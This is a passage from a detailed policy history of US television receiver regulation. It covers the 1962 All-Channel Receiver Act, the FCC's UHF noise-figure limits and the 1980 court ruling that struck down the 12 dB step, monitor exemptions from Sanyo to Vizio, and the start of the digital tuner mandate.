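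The FCC was restricting cable at the time, partly to protect UHF. A cable company that wanted to bring distant stations into one of the 100 largest markets first had to go through a formal hearing, in which the FCC considered, among other things, whether the service was consistent with the "healthy maintenance" of UHF broadcasting. Webbink thought the FCC was protecting an expensive way of giving viewers more choice from a cheaper one. His calculations leave out the programs viewers missed as a result, which may have been a larger loss than the $10 for the tuner.

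### When nearly every home had a tuner

Webbink expected the law to be easier to judge once almost every home could receive UHF. That happened in the 1970s. According to Broadcasting's *UHF* (1979), 89 percent of television homes could receive UHF in 1974, and 94 percent could by the fall of 1978.

The number of stations did not keep pace. Kittross reports 218 commercial UHF stations on the air in May 1979, only 36 more than in January 1970, compared with a gain of 94 in the six years before that. Broadcasters were using only 31 percent of their assigned UHF channels, compared with 87 percent of their VHF channels. If missing tuners had still been the main obstacle, growth should have continued as the last homes acquired them. Owners may have opened stations early in the most promising cities, expecting the audience to follow, which left only places that could not support another station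 whatever sets people owned.

UHF profits rose suddenly, much later than penetration did. UHF stations earned a combined $9.9 million in 1975, $64.8 million in 1976 and $71 million in 1977, according to Broadcasting magazine. By 1977 nearly three quarters of them were profitable, including 38 of the 56 that had no network affiliation. A broker told the magazine that two stations, which had recently sold for $10.5 million and $7.5 million, might have brought about $200,000 each in 1970. Even so, UHF stations earned only about 5 percent of the industry's total income in 1977.

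The tuner requirement cannot explain why this happened in 1976, since nearly nine in ten homes could already receive UHF in 1974. Another broker, Howard Stark, credited an advertising boom, saying that so much money had come into television that some overflowed to UHF. The requirement and the boom were probably both needed, since advertisers with money to spare would have had little reason to spend it on UHF stations that only a tenth of homes could watch.

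In 1978, in the middle of this recovery, the Senate Appropriations Committee said that "the intent of the All Channel Receiver Act of 1962 has not been realized". Judge Wald quoted the statement in her dissent from Tamm's 1980 opinion. The committee called UHF "sorely disadvantaged", added $750,000 to the FCC's budget, and told the agency to produce a plan for making UHF comparable with VHF as soon as practicable.

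The committee's test was demanding. UHF stations were surviving, and many were making good money, but their pictures were still worse and their audiences generally smaller. Commissioner Lee, who had once wanted to move all television to UHF, still regarded the Act as a major step toward equality. Kittross was less impressed when he reread his own 1959 complaints about the lack of competition in television, finding it "almost shocking to realize how little has changed".

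The FCC responded to the concern about UHF by setting up a task force with two years to make recommendations. The newsletter item *Sweeping UHF Probes* reported that one of the task force's first questions was how much consumers would pay for technical equality between the bands. In 1980 the task force concluded that neither stronger transmitters nor better receivers were likely to reduce UHF's disadvantage by much. For decades afterward the FCC made allowances for the weaker band. It counted only half the homes in a UHF station's market when it limited how much of the national audience one company's stations could reach. In 2013 it proposed ending this discount because digital television had made VHF the more troublesome band, as TV Technology's *FCC Considers Eliminating UHF TV Station Fee Discounts* explained.

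### Cable and the fourth network

Many people had hoped that UHF would make room for a fourth national network. The Overmyer Network, also called the United Network, launched in 1967 but soon failed, and Webbink cited a forecast that even by 1980 there would not be enough stations or viewers to support a fourth network. The forecast was right. *Selected FCC Regulatory Policies* (1979), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that most commercial stations were still affiliates of the three old networks, which supplied about two-thirds of the programs those affiliates showed.

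Fox began in 1986. That August, Broadcasting (1986) reported that the network had signed up stations covering 80 percent of the country, many of them on UHF. The main argument against crediting the tuner law with Fox's success is that Fox appeared only after the FCC had relaxed its restrictions on cable in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Cable systems delivered UHF and VHF stations over the same wire, which removed much of UHF's disadvantage in picture quality. On this view, cable made enough UHF stations viable to support a new network, and the FCC's earlier restrictions on cable had delayed it.

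UHF owners disagreed about cable in 1979. In Sacramento, the president of KTXL told Broadcasting that most local cable homes were at the edge of his coverage area, so cable brought him extra viewers. David Baltimore's station in Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, had depended on cable in the 1950s to reach many places. But newer systems carried more than thirty channels, including stations from New York and Philadelphia, and Baltimore said he had lost a third of his audience to them. William Putnam, who had doubted in 1962 that the tuner law would help UHF, blamed cable for the 1978 closing of his station in Greenfield, Massachusetts. Cable helped a UHF station most when it extended the station's reach without bringing in many competitors.

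In July 1985, a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's long-standing rules requiring cable systems to carry all nearby stations, which left the systems free to drop them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ruling on ‘Must-Carry’ Rules May Bring New Era in Cable TV*, the decision threatened to severely reduce viewing of independent and public stations.

The timing suggests that tuners helped make UHF stations profitable and that cable later helped make a fourth network possible. Cable can hardly explain the jump in UHF profits in 1976, since only 18 percent of television homes subscribed to it even in late 1978. Most viewers still watched over the air and needed a tuner to receive UHF. But the tuner law alone did not produce a fourth network in the eight years after UHF tuner penetration reached 94 percent, and cable was spreading during those years. Fox's UHF affiliates still depended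 on the mandated tuners to reach homes without cable.

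## The dispute over how well a required tuner must work

From 1964 every new television had a UHF tuner, but a tuner could cover all the UHF channels and still show a snowy picture on any station without a very strong signal. Set makers had little reason to fit a better one, because buyers could compare prices in a shop but not how a set would perform at home, where the signal might be much weaker. Commissioner Quello wrote in January 1978 that manufacturers had concentrated on cutting costs, and that owners generally noticed nothing wrong except perhaps more "snow" than on VHF. Poor tuners mainly hurt UHF stations, whose viewers could switch to a clearer VHF channel.

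The FCC therefore had to decide how good a tuner the law required. In 1962 it had promised Congress that it would require no more than an ordinary one. In 1978 it set a limit that manufacturers did not yet know how to meet in mass production, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 1980.

### What a noise figure measures

Engineers rate a tuner by its noise figure, which shows how much noise its circuits add to the small amount that any antenna delivers simply because it is warm. To find the noise figure, a technician replaces the antenna with a dummy at a standard temperature, measures all the noise at the receiver's output, and works out how much of it comes from the dummy. Tamm gave the formula in a note to his 1980 opinion:

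noise figure in decibels = 10 × log₁₀ (total output noise ÷ output noise due to the antenna alone)

A tuner that added no noise would have a ratio of 1 and a noise figure of 0 decibels (dB). If the total noise is twice the antenna's share, the noise figure is about 3 dB, and every further 3 dB doubles the total. The ratio equals 10 raised to the power of the noise figure divided by 10, so a noise figure of 18 dB corresponds to a ratio of 10 to the power 1.8, or about 63.

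| Noise figure | Where it applied | Total noise ÷ antenna noise | Signal needed for an equally clean picture (6 dB tuner = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 dB | First UHF limit | 63 | 16 |
| 14 dB | First step of the 1978 order | 25 | 6.3 |
| 12 dB | Second step of the 1978 order | 16 | 4 |
| 8 dB | Typical VHF tuner, upper end | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 dB | Typical VHF tuner, lower end | 4 | 1 |

At the time of the court case, UHF tuners had average noise figures of 14 to 18 dB, compared with 6 to 8 dB for VHF tuners. Even a 14 dB UHF tuner therefore needed four to six times as much signal as a typical VHF tuner to give an equally clean picture, and UHF signals were usually weaker.

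The FCC also calculated that the average viewer would rate a picture one grade higher, on a six-grade scale from "unusable" to "excellent", if the noise figure fell by 6 dB. With a cut of 4 dB, about a third of viewers would see that much improvement. A station would have had to quadruple its transmitter power to match the 6 dB cut, which was expensive, and impossible for a station already at the legal maximum.

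### Click-stops and antennas

Besides being noisier, the UHF half of a set could be harder to tune. A VHF knob clicked into position at each channel, while many UHF dials turned smoothly, like a radio's, so the viewer had to hunt for the station. In 1970 the FCC required detent, or click-stop, tuning for UHF too, which also helped viewers avoid interference from adjacent channels. In 1976 the FCC required any set with a VHF antenna to have a UHF antenna as well.

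Later versions of both rules were still in force in June 2026, under *TV broadcast receivers* in the Code of Federal Regulations. A viewer must be able to tune UHF about as accurately as VHF, with about the same time and effort. If the VHF tuner has fixed positions for its channels, the UHF tuner needs at least six, and the owner must be able to reset them without tools. Five pushbuttons and a separate manual knob count as six. The UHF controls must be comparable to the VHF controls in size, location and legibility, and a maker that provides remote control for VHF must also provide it for UHF.

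These rules compared UHF tuning with VHF tuning on the same set, so the FCC did not have to decide how easy tuning ought to be. A manufacturer could hardly comply by making the VHF knob awkward, because buyers would notice in the shop. Noise was harder to regulate this way, since buyers could not easily judge it before taking the set home.

### How "adequately" got into the Act

The original bill would have let the FCC set "minimum performance standards" for television sets. Many witnesses in 1962, including Representative Kenneth Roberts, thought this too broad. Roberts told a Senate subcommittee that the FCC should have only enough power over sets to make sure they could receive every channel. He did not want it to require color or a certain size of picture tube or speaker. The House committee struck the phrase and gave the FCC power to require only that sets "be capable of receiving" all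 television frequencies.

The committee wrote in its report that buyers should get "comparable reception from UHF and VHF stations", and that a set that fell short of the committee's intent would be "a fraud on the public". It also wrote that sets should give satisfactory reception wherever one could expect it "in the light of the normal state of receiver development at the time". The judges later disagreed about how to reconcile these passages.

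On May 11, 1962, FCC chairman Minow wrote to Senator Pastore that good intentions in a committee report might not be enough. Under the House wording, the FCC might be powerless to stop sets with "only the barest capability" for UHF. Minow reasoned that competition would have produced good tuners if buyers had strongly wanted UHF from the start. While demand was low, a few manufacturers might instead fit "a mere token UHF receiver component" and undercut "their more conscientious rivals". In the 1950s, manufacturers that fitted any UHF tuner at all had faced the same cost disadvantage.

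Minow asked for authority over two characteristics of the UHF tuner, its noise figure and its sensitivity, each relative to VHF. Sensitivity measures how strong a signal a set needs to produce a satisfactory picture. In return, he promised that the FCC would seek adequate reception, "not the best possible capability", and would base its limits on the "average characteristics of UHF receivers available on the open market today". The Senate committee accepted these assurances, described the new authority as "narrow in scope", and inserted the word "adequately" before "receiving".

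The FCC then set the limit at 18 dB. Even the worst receiver produced had to meet it, so most did somewhat better.

### The push for quieter tuners

The 18 dB limit stayed in place through the 1960s and most of the 1970s, while electronics improved greatly. In August 1975 the Council for UHF Broadcasting, a broadcasters' group, asked the FCC to lower it to 14 dB within six months, 12 dB within eighteen months and 10 dB within thirty. The group pointed out that European tuners already had lower noise figures, and it blamed American manufacturers for competing on price and neglecting UHF performance.

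The comparison with Europe was not quite fair. European tuners were quieter partly because their input circuits let in a wide range of frequencies. American sets used a more selective circuit to keep out other stations, which mattered more in the United States because it had divided its UHF band into 70 closely spaced channels.

Poor selectivity also left channels empty. Because sets could not always separate certain pairs of channels, the FCC required a minimum distance between stations on those channels. Engineers called these restrictions "taboos". If manufacturers had made tuners quieter by letting in more unwanted signals, it would have been harder for the FCC to relax the taboos and allow more UHF stations, which was the purpose of helping UHF.

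The FCC opened a formal proceeding in 1976 and hired Texas Instruments to design a better receiver, but progress was slow. In an exchange of memos in December 1977, Charles Ferris, the FCC's new chairman, and Quello agreed that UHF needed urgent attention (Ferris and Quello, 1977, *Improvement of UHF Broadcasting*). Quello told Ferris that the FCC still lacked enough data to set reasonable limits, but could "responsibly extrapolate current trends in technology" and require manufacturers to meet them in the near future. He also wrote that public television, which depended heavily on UHF, could in theory reach 80 percent of the population, but only about 60 percent actually received it because its signals were so poor.

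Texas Instruments' work at first seemed to support a steep cut, because the company claimed that a 10 dB tuner was feasible with existing components. But at an FCC panel in May 1978 its own expert, Clinton Hartmann, recommended only 14 dB because he was uncertain about anything lower. Lawrence Middlekamp, of the FCC's laboratory staff, later told the commissioners that the company's figures were theoretical. He said it had never supplied even a single "queen bee" tuner that met 12 dB, and that ordinary production sets would vary more.

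Other FCC engineers were just as cautious. Paul Fox told the commissioners that to reach 12 dB "we're really going to have to pull some rabbits out of the hat". Ray Spence, the chief engineer, saw no evidence that manufacturers could go below 14 dB by any given date without making the taboo problem worse.

In August 1978 the commissioners ordered the reduction anyway, in two steps. The limit would be 14 dB for new models from October 1979 and for all sets from October 1981. It would then fall to 12 dB for new models from October 1982 and for all sets from October 1984. The gap between the two dates at each step allowed for the industry's three-year redesign cycle. The FCC also relaxed the test slightly by requiring only 97.5 percent of the sets within a model, rather than all of them, to meet the limit on their worst channel.

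*Separate Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello* called the new noise levels "long overdue", though Quello did not expect them to make UHF instantly comparable with VHF. Robert E. Lee, though a longtime champion of UHF, dissented from the 12 dB step, which he called "wishful thinking". Commissioner Margita White also dissented from it, because she saw no evidence for the figure and thought it might hold back other improvements in UHF reception.

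The commissioners were also unclear about what would happen if manufacturers could not meet the second deadline. The written order allowed the FCC to change the timetable as it learned more, but Ferris had said at a public meeting that "there aren't going to be any waivers" once the 12 dB limit was final.

### What the court allowed the FCC to require

The manufacturers' association challenged the 12 dB step, but not the 14 dB one, in the federal appeals court in Washington. In 1980 the court ruled 2-1, in an opinion written by Judge Tamm, that the 1962 Act did not authorize the 12 dB step.

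Tamm thought the FCC could tighten its limits as technology improved beyond the receivers of 1962, gradually bringing UHF closer to VHF. He based this reading on the House committee's reference to the normal state of receiver development "at the time".

But Congress had refused to give the FCC general power over performance, and had accepted "adequately" only after Minow promised modest standards. Tamm concluded that the FCC could require only what existing technology could achieve, and could not set a limit in the hope that manufacturers would later find a way to meet it. A limit also had to be commercially feasible given the FCC's other rules for broadcasting and receivers, so it was not enough that the best laboratory could meet it.

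The rest followed mainly from the FCC's own admissions. The FCC had written that manufacturers could reach even 14 dB only with some of the best components available, and that going lower without losing selectivity would take "significant new engineering work". It had explained that manufacturers could already achieve any two of three goals, but not all three together: a 12 dB noise figure, no increase in interference from other stations, and a reasonable cost. The FCC believed that they would soon manage all three, and named better transistors and better wiring between the antenna terminals and the tuner as likely improvements, but it could not say that these would be enough.

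Ferris had told his colleagues that they were dealing with "elements of faith rather than fact". Tamm wrote that this faith was "no substitute for present engineering capability" and that the necessary breakthrough might come soon or not at all. The court vacated the 12 dB limit.

### Wald's dissent

Judge Wald, in *Electronic Industries Ass'n Consumer Electronics Group v. Federal Communications Commission*, thought the Act let the FCC require modest improvements from manufacturers. Congress had left the meaning of "adequately" to the FCC, and congressional committees had wanted buyers to get comparable reception on UHF and VHF. She did not think the phrase about the normal state of receiver development ruled out a standard that manufacturers could reach with reasonable effort.

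She did not think Minow's promise settled the matter. Read literally, it would have held the FCC to the average receiver of 1962 forever, and the majority had not read it that way either. Since the judges agreed that the promise allowed for some progress, she thought they should interpret it in light of what Congress wanted the Act to achieve. She also pointed out that the Senate Appropriations Committee, in its 1978 instructions on UHF, had asked for dates for goals "such as noise-level reductions".

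She also argued that the 12 dB limit passed the majority's own test. FCC staff had examined 621 television receivers by January 1977, and 169 of them, about 27 percent, had a maximum noise figure of 12 dB or less. General Instrument, which made tuners, had told the FCC that its products consistently measured no more than 12 dB. Some European models routinely met the limit. Because the FCC had not yet set a selectivity standard, she doubted that a court could say manufacturers would have to sacrifice too much selectivity. She would have left that judgment to the FCC's engineers and commissioners.

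Her main worry was that, under the majority's rule, the FCC could stop manufacturers from making worse tuners but could only "watch and wait" if they stopped improving them.

Her figures on existing sets were weaker evidence than she suggested. In the tests, 27 percent of the sets met 12 dB, but this did not show that manufacturers could build models of which 97.5 percent would meet it. The tests did not show that the quiet sets were also good at rejecting other stations. The majority's argument was stronger on this point, because the FCC itself said that no current models met all three goals in ordinary production.

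Her worry about incentives was more serious. If the FCC may require only what manufacturers have already shown they can do, manufacturers who dislike regulation have a reason not to show it. But they would all have to hold back, because a single company that sold a quieter tuner at a reasonable price would give the FCC grounds to require the same from everyone else. A specialist such as General Instrument had some reason to sell such a tuner, since tuners were its business and it stood to gain if set makers needed better ones.

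### What manufacturers did next

Two years after the decision, most of the industry could meet the limit the court had struck down. *Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello* (November 18, 1982) cites an FCC staff estimate that about 60 percent of manufacturers, accounting for about 80 percent of the market, would comply with a 12 dB limit. Quello said manufacturers had clearly shown that 12 dB was well within the state of the art. The vacated order would have required only new designs to meet 12 dB by then and given other sets until October 1984.

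This estimate was good evidence for the FCC's 1978 forecast and for Wald's view that four years was a reasonable period. It also shows that Lee, White and the FCC's engineers had been too pessimistic. But Quello left an important question open by not saying whether the quieter tuners rejected unwanted signals as well as the older ones. Cost was evidently not a major obstacle, since sets that met the limit already dominated the market.

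But the figures show that manufacturers kept improving their tuners after the court removed the 12 dB deadline, contrary to Wald's fear that they would stop without a rule.

Quello credited the FCC, saying the market had been "virtually indifferent" to noise until the FCC acted. His claim has some merit, because manufacturers had spent about two years, a large part of one redesign cycle, preparing for a 12 dB limit before the court vacated it. They also still had to meet the 14 dB limit, which would have forced the worst of them to improve. But Quello himself had written in January 1978, before the FCC ordered anything, that progress in semiconductors seemed to be gradually lowering noise figures. The record does not separate these causes, so it is unclear what manufacturers would have done if the FCC had never proposed the lower limit.

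The decision also left the FCC free to try again. Tamm had ruled that it could require whatever existing technology could achieve, and by 1982 that apparently included 12 dB. A 12 dB limit would require the slower companies to match the quieter sets their competitors already sold, rather than require the whole industry to invent something. An index entry for the FCC's *UHF Television Receiver Noise Figures* records instructions to the staff to prepare a formal proposal to lower the limit from 14 dB to 12 dB.

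Opponents asked why the FCC needed a limit that 80 percent of sets already met. Quello answered that one could make the same case for abolishing speed limits. He wanted the rule to keep manufacturers from letting quality slip again, and thought it would cost them little. The opponents also said that viewers would not notice a further 2 dB improvement. Quello replied that the total improvement of 6 dB, from 18 dB to 12 dB, would be "very significant". That was true, but the 14 dB limit had already secured 4 dB of it. The last 2 dB was equivalent to raising a station's power by a little under 60 percent. The FCC itself estimated that even a 4 dB cut would move only a third of viewers up one grade, which gives the opponents' claim about viewers some support.

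Some opponents preferred a comparative rule, under which a set would pass if its UHF noise figure was within, say, 2 dB of its VHF figure. Quello objected that manufacturers might find it cheaper to make the VHF tuner noisier than to make the UHF tuner quieter. VHF signals were usually strong enough that owners would hardly notice, and UHF viewers would gain nothing. The FCC did have one comparative rule, which allowed a set's average UHF sensitivity to be up to 8 dB worse than its VHF sensitivity (Code of Federal Regulations, 2006). But the fixed noise limit also applied, so a manufacturer could not comply just by making VHF worse.

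The 12 dB proposal did not lead to a new limit. The maximum was still 14 dB when the FCC discussed the rule again in *Filing of UHF Noise Figure Performance Measurements* (1995), and it was the same in 2006. If the staff's 1982 estimate was right, the court's decision does not explain this outcome, because the FCC had the authority to adopt a 12 dB limit based on the sets then on sale. Wald's picture of an agency forced to wait for manufacturers fits the years just after the ruling better than the years after 1982.

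The FCC was also supervising manufacturers less closely. In January 1984 it moved televisions from certification, in which it approved equipment before sale, to verification, in which manufacturers tested their own products and kept the results. In *Dissenting Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello* (1984), Quello asked how the FCC could enforce its noise limit or the 1962 Act without knowing who was selling sets or whether they complied.

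His fear of having no information at all did not quite come true, because in the mid-1990s manufacturers still had to send the FCC noise measurements for each new model. Their trade association then asked the FCC to drop this duty too, arguing that past reports showed high compliance. Nobody else filed comments. The FCC agreed in *UHF Noise Figure Performance Measurements* (1996), saying it expected no decline in compliance. From August 1996 it relied on manufacturers' own tests and on the random samples it had said it would take. Without the reports, the FCC would have had more trouble noticing a decline.

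The 14 dB limit never applied to digital reception, for which the FCC requires only a "useable" picture and sound. In December 2025, the FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) repealed the limit and the 8 dB comparison as analog provisions that were no longer relevant. It kept the rules on UHF knobs, pushbuttons and antennas.

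## Screens that escaped the rule because they were not television receivers

The 1962 Act applies only to apparatus "designed to receive" broadcast television, and by the 1980s people were also buying screens for other purposes. If a screen was not a television receiver, its maker did not have to fit a UHF tuner or, later, a digital one.

### A display for channels 3 and 4

In 1981 Sanyo began making the Specific Signal Display Device, a screen for home computers, video games, videotape recorders and cable systems. Game consoles and similar equipment usually sent their pictures to a television as a broadcast-style signal on channel 3 or 4, and the owner chose whichever channel no local station was using. Sanyo's display therefore needed a tuner, but only for those two channels.

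Sanyo asked the FCC to waive the all-channel rule for a display it described as a cheaper choice for people who already had cable. In July 1984 the FCC replied that Sanyo did not need a waiver, because the All-Channel Receiver Act covered only devices "intended for reception of over-the-air signals". Commissioner Quello dissented. The Association of Maximum Service Telecasters, which had fought in 1962 to protect VHF stations, went to court to defend the UHF requirement.

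In the D.C. Circuit's *Association of Maximum Service Telecasters v. Federal Communications Commission* (1988), Judge Starr explained that the two sides disagreed about the word "designed". The broadcasters argued that a device is designed to receive television if it is technically able to. Sanyo's display had a tuner, an oscillator and other standard parts of a television set, and it could pick up a local station on channel 3 or 4. The broadcasters argued that any device able to receive even one broadcast channel was a television receiver and therefore had to receive every channel.

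The FCC argued that "designed" means "intended". Sanyo intended its display to serve as a monitor, a screen with no tuner, and both sides agreed that the Act did not cover monitors. The display could receive broadcasts only through a "happenstance of current technology", because cable and games used broadcast channels. The FCC expected later equipment to send pictures to the screen without a tuner.

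### Why the FCC won

Starr thought the wording slightly favored the FCC's reading. The same sentence of the Act requires television receivers to be "capable" of receiving all frequencies, so Congress could have used that word to define them as well. His dictionary also gave "intend" as a synonym for "design". But he found the broadcasters' reading sensible too, and neither the rest of the Act nor the committee reports settled the question.

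He therefore held that the Act was ambiguous. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, a court then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so a court today would have to choose the better reading itself.

Starr found the FCC's reading reasonable because it served the Act's purpose of helping UHF compete with VHF. Sanyo's display treated the two bands alike because it showed whatever the cable system delivered. It was useless for ordinary broadcast viewing unless the owner wanted only channel 3 or 4.

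The broadcasters' best practical objection was their fear that cable companies would drop the less popular UHF stations after the 1985 ruling on cable carriage. The FCC answered that if a cable system did not carry a station, the subscriber's choice of screen made no difference. That was true only for viewing over cable. The owner of an ordinary television could connect an antenna and watch the missing station, but the owner of a Sanyo display could not.

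Starr argued more persuasively that few people would buy the display instead of a television, because it would have left them dependent on cable and its monthly fees. He cited no sales figures and relied on what a rational consumer would do, but the broadcasters' fear was just as speculative.

The broadcasters also complained that the FCC was inconsistent because it still applied its interference rules for television receivers to Sanyo's display. The D.C. Circuit saw no contradiction. The tuner's oscillator generated a radio signal that could disturb other equipment whether or not anyone used the display to watch broadcasts. The reason for the interference rules therefore applied to the display, even though the reason for requiring UHF reception did not.

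### The monitor exemption in the digital rules

Set makers tried to use the Sanyo ruling against the digital tuner requirement. Thomson argued that a set without a digital tuner, like Sanyo's display, posed no threat to UHF, so the Act did not cover it. The FCC's *Second Report and Order and Second Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2002), the Digital Tuner Order, rejected the comparison because Sanyo had not intended its display for watching broadcasts.

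The order left room for true monitors. The FCC wrote that a screen made only for digital cable or satellite would be lawful, and that the Act gave it no power over a screen that could not receive any broadcasts. Broadcasters asked for a label warning buyers that such a screen "Will Not Receive Over-The-Air Broadcast Signals". Manufacturers replied that they and retailers already had good reason to be truthful, since misled customers return what they buy. The FCC declined to require the label, saying it did not know when or whether such products would reach the market.

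When the appeals court upheld the order in 2003, Judge Roberts noted that cable and satellite subscribers who did not want to pay for a digital tuner could buy a monitor. TV Technology's *Court Upholds FCC Tuner Mandate* described the same option for manufacturers as a "workaround", because a company that removed the analog tuner would have no duty to add a digital one.

It is hard to tell how many companies did this, because the trade used the word "monitor" loosely. The FCC cited an April 2002 guide that listed 351 models of high-definition monitor and only 23 televisions with built-in digital tuners. But a "monitor" in this sense was any screen that needed a separate box for digital broadcasts, and it could still have an analog tuner. Three Sony plasma models described in TV Technology's *By Any Other Name*, from October 2004, show the difference:

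| Sony model | Analog reception | Digital reception | Position under the digital rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFM-42B1 | No | No | Exempt |
| KE-42M1 | Yes | No | Covered; lawful to ship only during the phase-in |
| KDE-42XBR950 | Yes | Yes | Covered and compliant |

Companies were using the exemption by 2004. The trade magazine TWICE reported in January 2005 that many plasma screens and front projectors were being sold without a tuner. Digital tuners added as much as $300 to the price of a set, and many buyers had cable or satellite boxes and would never use the tuner. Later that year, TV Technology's *How Many Tuner Enforcers Does It Take?* said manufacturers were shipping more monitors without tuners, but called the trend "largely undocumented". Gary Shapiro, the head of the manufacturers' association, warned that an earlier deadline might lead companies to replace small televisions with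 tunerless monitors, according to Next TV's *FCC Accelerates a Tuner Mandate*.

No such shift was visible by January 2006. Richard Dinsmore, marketing director of the company that made RCA sets, told TWICE that retailers were moving away from monitors to avoid confusing customers, and that "we are not seeing the demand for monitors any longer". He put the extra cost of a digital tuner at $50 to $80 by then. Until March 2006, companies could save that cost on half of their mid-size sets by leaving out only the digital tuner, so they had less reason to remove the analog tuner as well. By the time they lost that option, leaving out the digital tuner saved much less.

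### Hospital screens, treadmills and computer boards

Other companies kept an analog tuner in their products and argued that nobody would use it to watch broadcasts. The FCC rejected this argument, although a similar one had earlier worked for Sanyo.

In 2006 a company called PDI asked the FCC to exempt its hospital screens. The screens had no place to attach an antenna, drew power through the cable that carried the picture, and worked only as part of a system sold to health care providers. The FCC held that they were television receivers because they could show broadcasts from a separate antenna connected through the cable. Without digital tuners, the screens would lose those stations when analog broadcasting ended. The FCC gave PDI extra time to comply but no exemption.

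The exercise equipment maker Precor sold small screens for treadmills and other machines in commercial gyms, where a central cable or satellite feed supplied the programs. The screens cost more than $1,000 each, and Precor said it did not sell them to consumers. They contained analog tuners but, as installed, did not receive broadcasts. In its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2008), the FCC held that they were receivers because they could receive broadcasts, and proposed a fine. It also found used units for sale online and thought some would probably end up with consumers who did not know the screens' limits. The previous year it had rejected a similar but weaker defense from Regent, which said most of its customers were businesses and schools that used its sets as monitors, although Costco and Best Buy also sold them.

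These decisions can be reconciled with the Sanyo ruling, though not on the manufacturer's intent alone. A buyer of a used Precor screen might try to use it as a small television, whereas Sanyo's display would have made a very poor one because it could receive two channels at most. But the FCC's stated reason in the Precor case was broader. If the ability to receive broadcasts is enough to bring a screen under the rule, as the broadcasters had argued in the 1980s, the rule should have covered Sanyo's display too.

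The FCC also applied the rule to devices sold without a screen. Hauppauge sold circuit boards that let a personal computer receive television, and argued that a board was only a computer component. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2009) rejected this argument, stating that the boards' advertised purpose was to receive television and that even a phone had to comply if it could receive broadcast channels. The case ended in a consent decree, according to TV Technology's *FCC Releases Consent Decree, Cancels Investigation of Hauppauge for Analog-only TV Sales*.

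Syntax-Brillian shipped sets with analog tuners but no digital ones, and argued that marking them "HD-Ready" gave buyers fair notice. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order and Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2008) held that the label did not exempt the sets as monitors, because the exemption covered only screens that could not receive any broadcasts. Oddly, in the last years of analog television, a company could therefore lawfully ship a new screen that received no stations but not one that received only analog stations.

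### Vizio's displays, 2016 to 2018

The best-documented use of the exemption came in 2016, almost a decade after the digital requirement took full effect. Vizio, a large manufacturer known for low prices, left the tuner out of its new P-series and sold the sets as "home theater displays". They measured 50 to 75 inches, had built-in streaming, and were otherwise much like televisions. Consumer Reports' *Are the new 4K Vizio SmartCast TVs really TVs?* found that Vizio also planned to omit the tuner from all of its M-series and most of its E-series SmartCast sets. Only the cheaper D-series would keep tuners in every model.

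Vizio said its research showed that fewer than 10 percent of viewers watched over-the-air broadcasts, and that removing the tuner would make the sets simpler for everyone else. The company did not mention cost, but Pete Putman, a display expert, told TV Technology that the change would save about $10 per set, or 1 percent of the price of the smallest model (*Vizio Makes ATSC Tuner-Free 4KTVs*). A Washington media lawyer told the publication that similar sets had "flopped with consumers" during the digital transition.

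An external tuner typically cost $40 to $100, according to Consumer Reports. Built-in tuners, at about $10 each, would have cost $1,000 for every 100 buyers. If 10 of those buyers used an antenna, they would have spent $400 to $1,000 on external tuners. On Vizio's own figure, leaving out the tuner could have saved buyers as a group a little money, provided Vizio passed on the $10. This comparison leaves out the trouble of discovering the missing tuner at home, and it becomes less favorable to Vizio as more people give up cable. If an external tuner costs $40, built-in tuners are cheaper overall once more than a quarter of buyers need one.

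More people were giving up cable, and Vizio changed course within two years. In 2017 only the D-series had tuners, but in 2018 every model did, according to TV Technology's *Vizio Embraces ATSC 1.0 Tuners & HDR In New 4K TVs*. APH Networks' *Vizio courts cord cutters, challenges OLED, and adds new HDR options* described the change as an attempt to attract people who had dropped cable. Vizio also went back to calling its products TVs. Engadget's *The real star of Vizio's 2018 TV lineup is value* (2018) noted that buyers could once again watch broadcast channels "just like with the competition", which suggests that rival manufacturers had kept their tuners.

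The exemption therefore seems to have weakened the tuner requirement only slightly, mainly because most manufacturers did not use it for long. A tuner cost about $10, so they saved little by leaving it out and risked losing customers who expected a television to receive local stations. If the required part had been expensive and buyers had not missed it, many more companies would probably have used the exemption.

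### Capability, intended use and function

A regulator can define a product by what it is able to do, by what its maker intends it for, or by the function it serves for its owner. The choice changes which of these screens a tuner rule would cover:

| Question used to define a television | Sanyo's display | Precor's gym screen | Vizio's 2016 display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it receive any broadcast channel? | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
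| Did the maker intend it for broadcasts? | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Will people use it as a household television? | Not covered | Only if resold | Covered |

Capability is the easiest of these to check, because an inspector can open the device and look for a tuner. But a capability test can impose pointless costs, such as that of putting a UHF tuner in a screen for video games. It also lets a manufacturer avoid the rule by removing the capability, as Vizio did, which is a serious weakness when the rule is meant to make that capability universal.

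A test based on intended use exempts specialized products, but most of the evidence of intent comes from the manufacturer. A company can change its advertising or customer list much more easily than its circuits, and second-hand buyers need not use the device as the company intended.

Defining a television by its function would have covered Vizio's displays, which people bought for their living rooms. But the FCC would then have had to predict how people would use a product before it went on sale. That use can also change, since a large computer monitor becomes a household's main television if the owner starts streaming programs on it. To cover such screens, the FCC would have had to require tuners in many monitors used only for office work. It would probably also have needed a new law.

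## The 2002 order requiring digital tuners and the court challenge

Forty years after the UHF law, the FCC required digital tuners mainly so that it could end analog broadcasting and put some of the frequencies to other uses. A digital station sends its pictures and sound as a stream of bits, which an analog set cannot decode. The same number of stations needs much less room with digital broadcasting, because digital stations can use neighboring channels, while analog stations have to leave many channels around them empty to avoid interference.

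### The 2006 target and its exception

The FCC started looking into digital television in 1987, at broadcasters' request. By 1997 it had chosen a technical standard and set the end of 2006 as its target for ending analog broadcasts. Each station received a second channel for digital broadcasts in the meantime. Congress then wrote the 2006 date into law. It wanted some of the recovered frequencies for police and fire departments and planned to auction others.

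Congress did not want to cut off large numbers of viewers, so it made the date conditional. The FCC had to let analog broadcasts continue in any market where 15 percent or more of television households could not receive digital broadcasts. A household counted as able to receive them if it owned a digital set or a converter box, or if it subscribed to a cable or satellite service that carried a digital channel from every local digital broadcaster.

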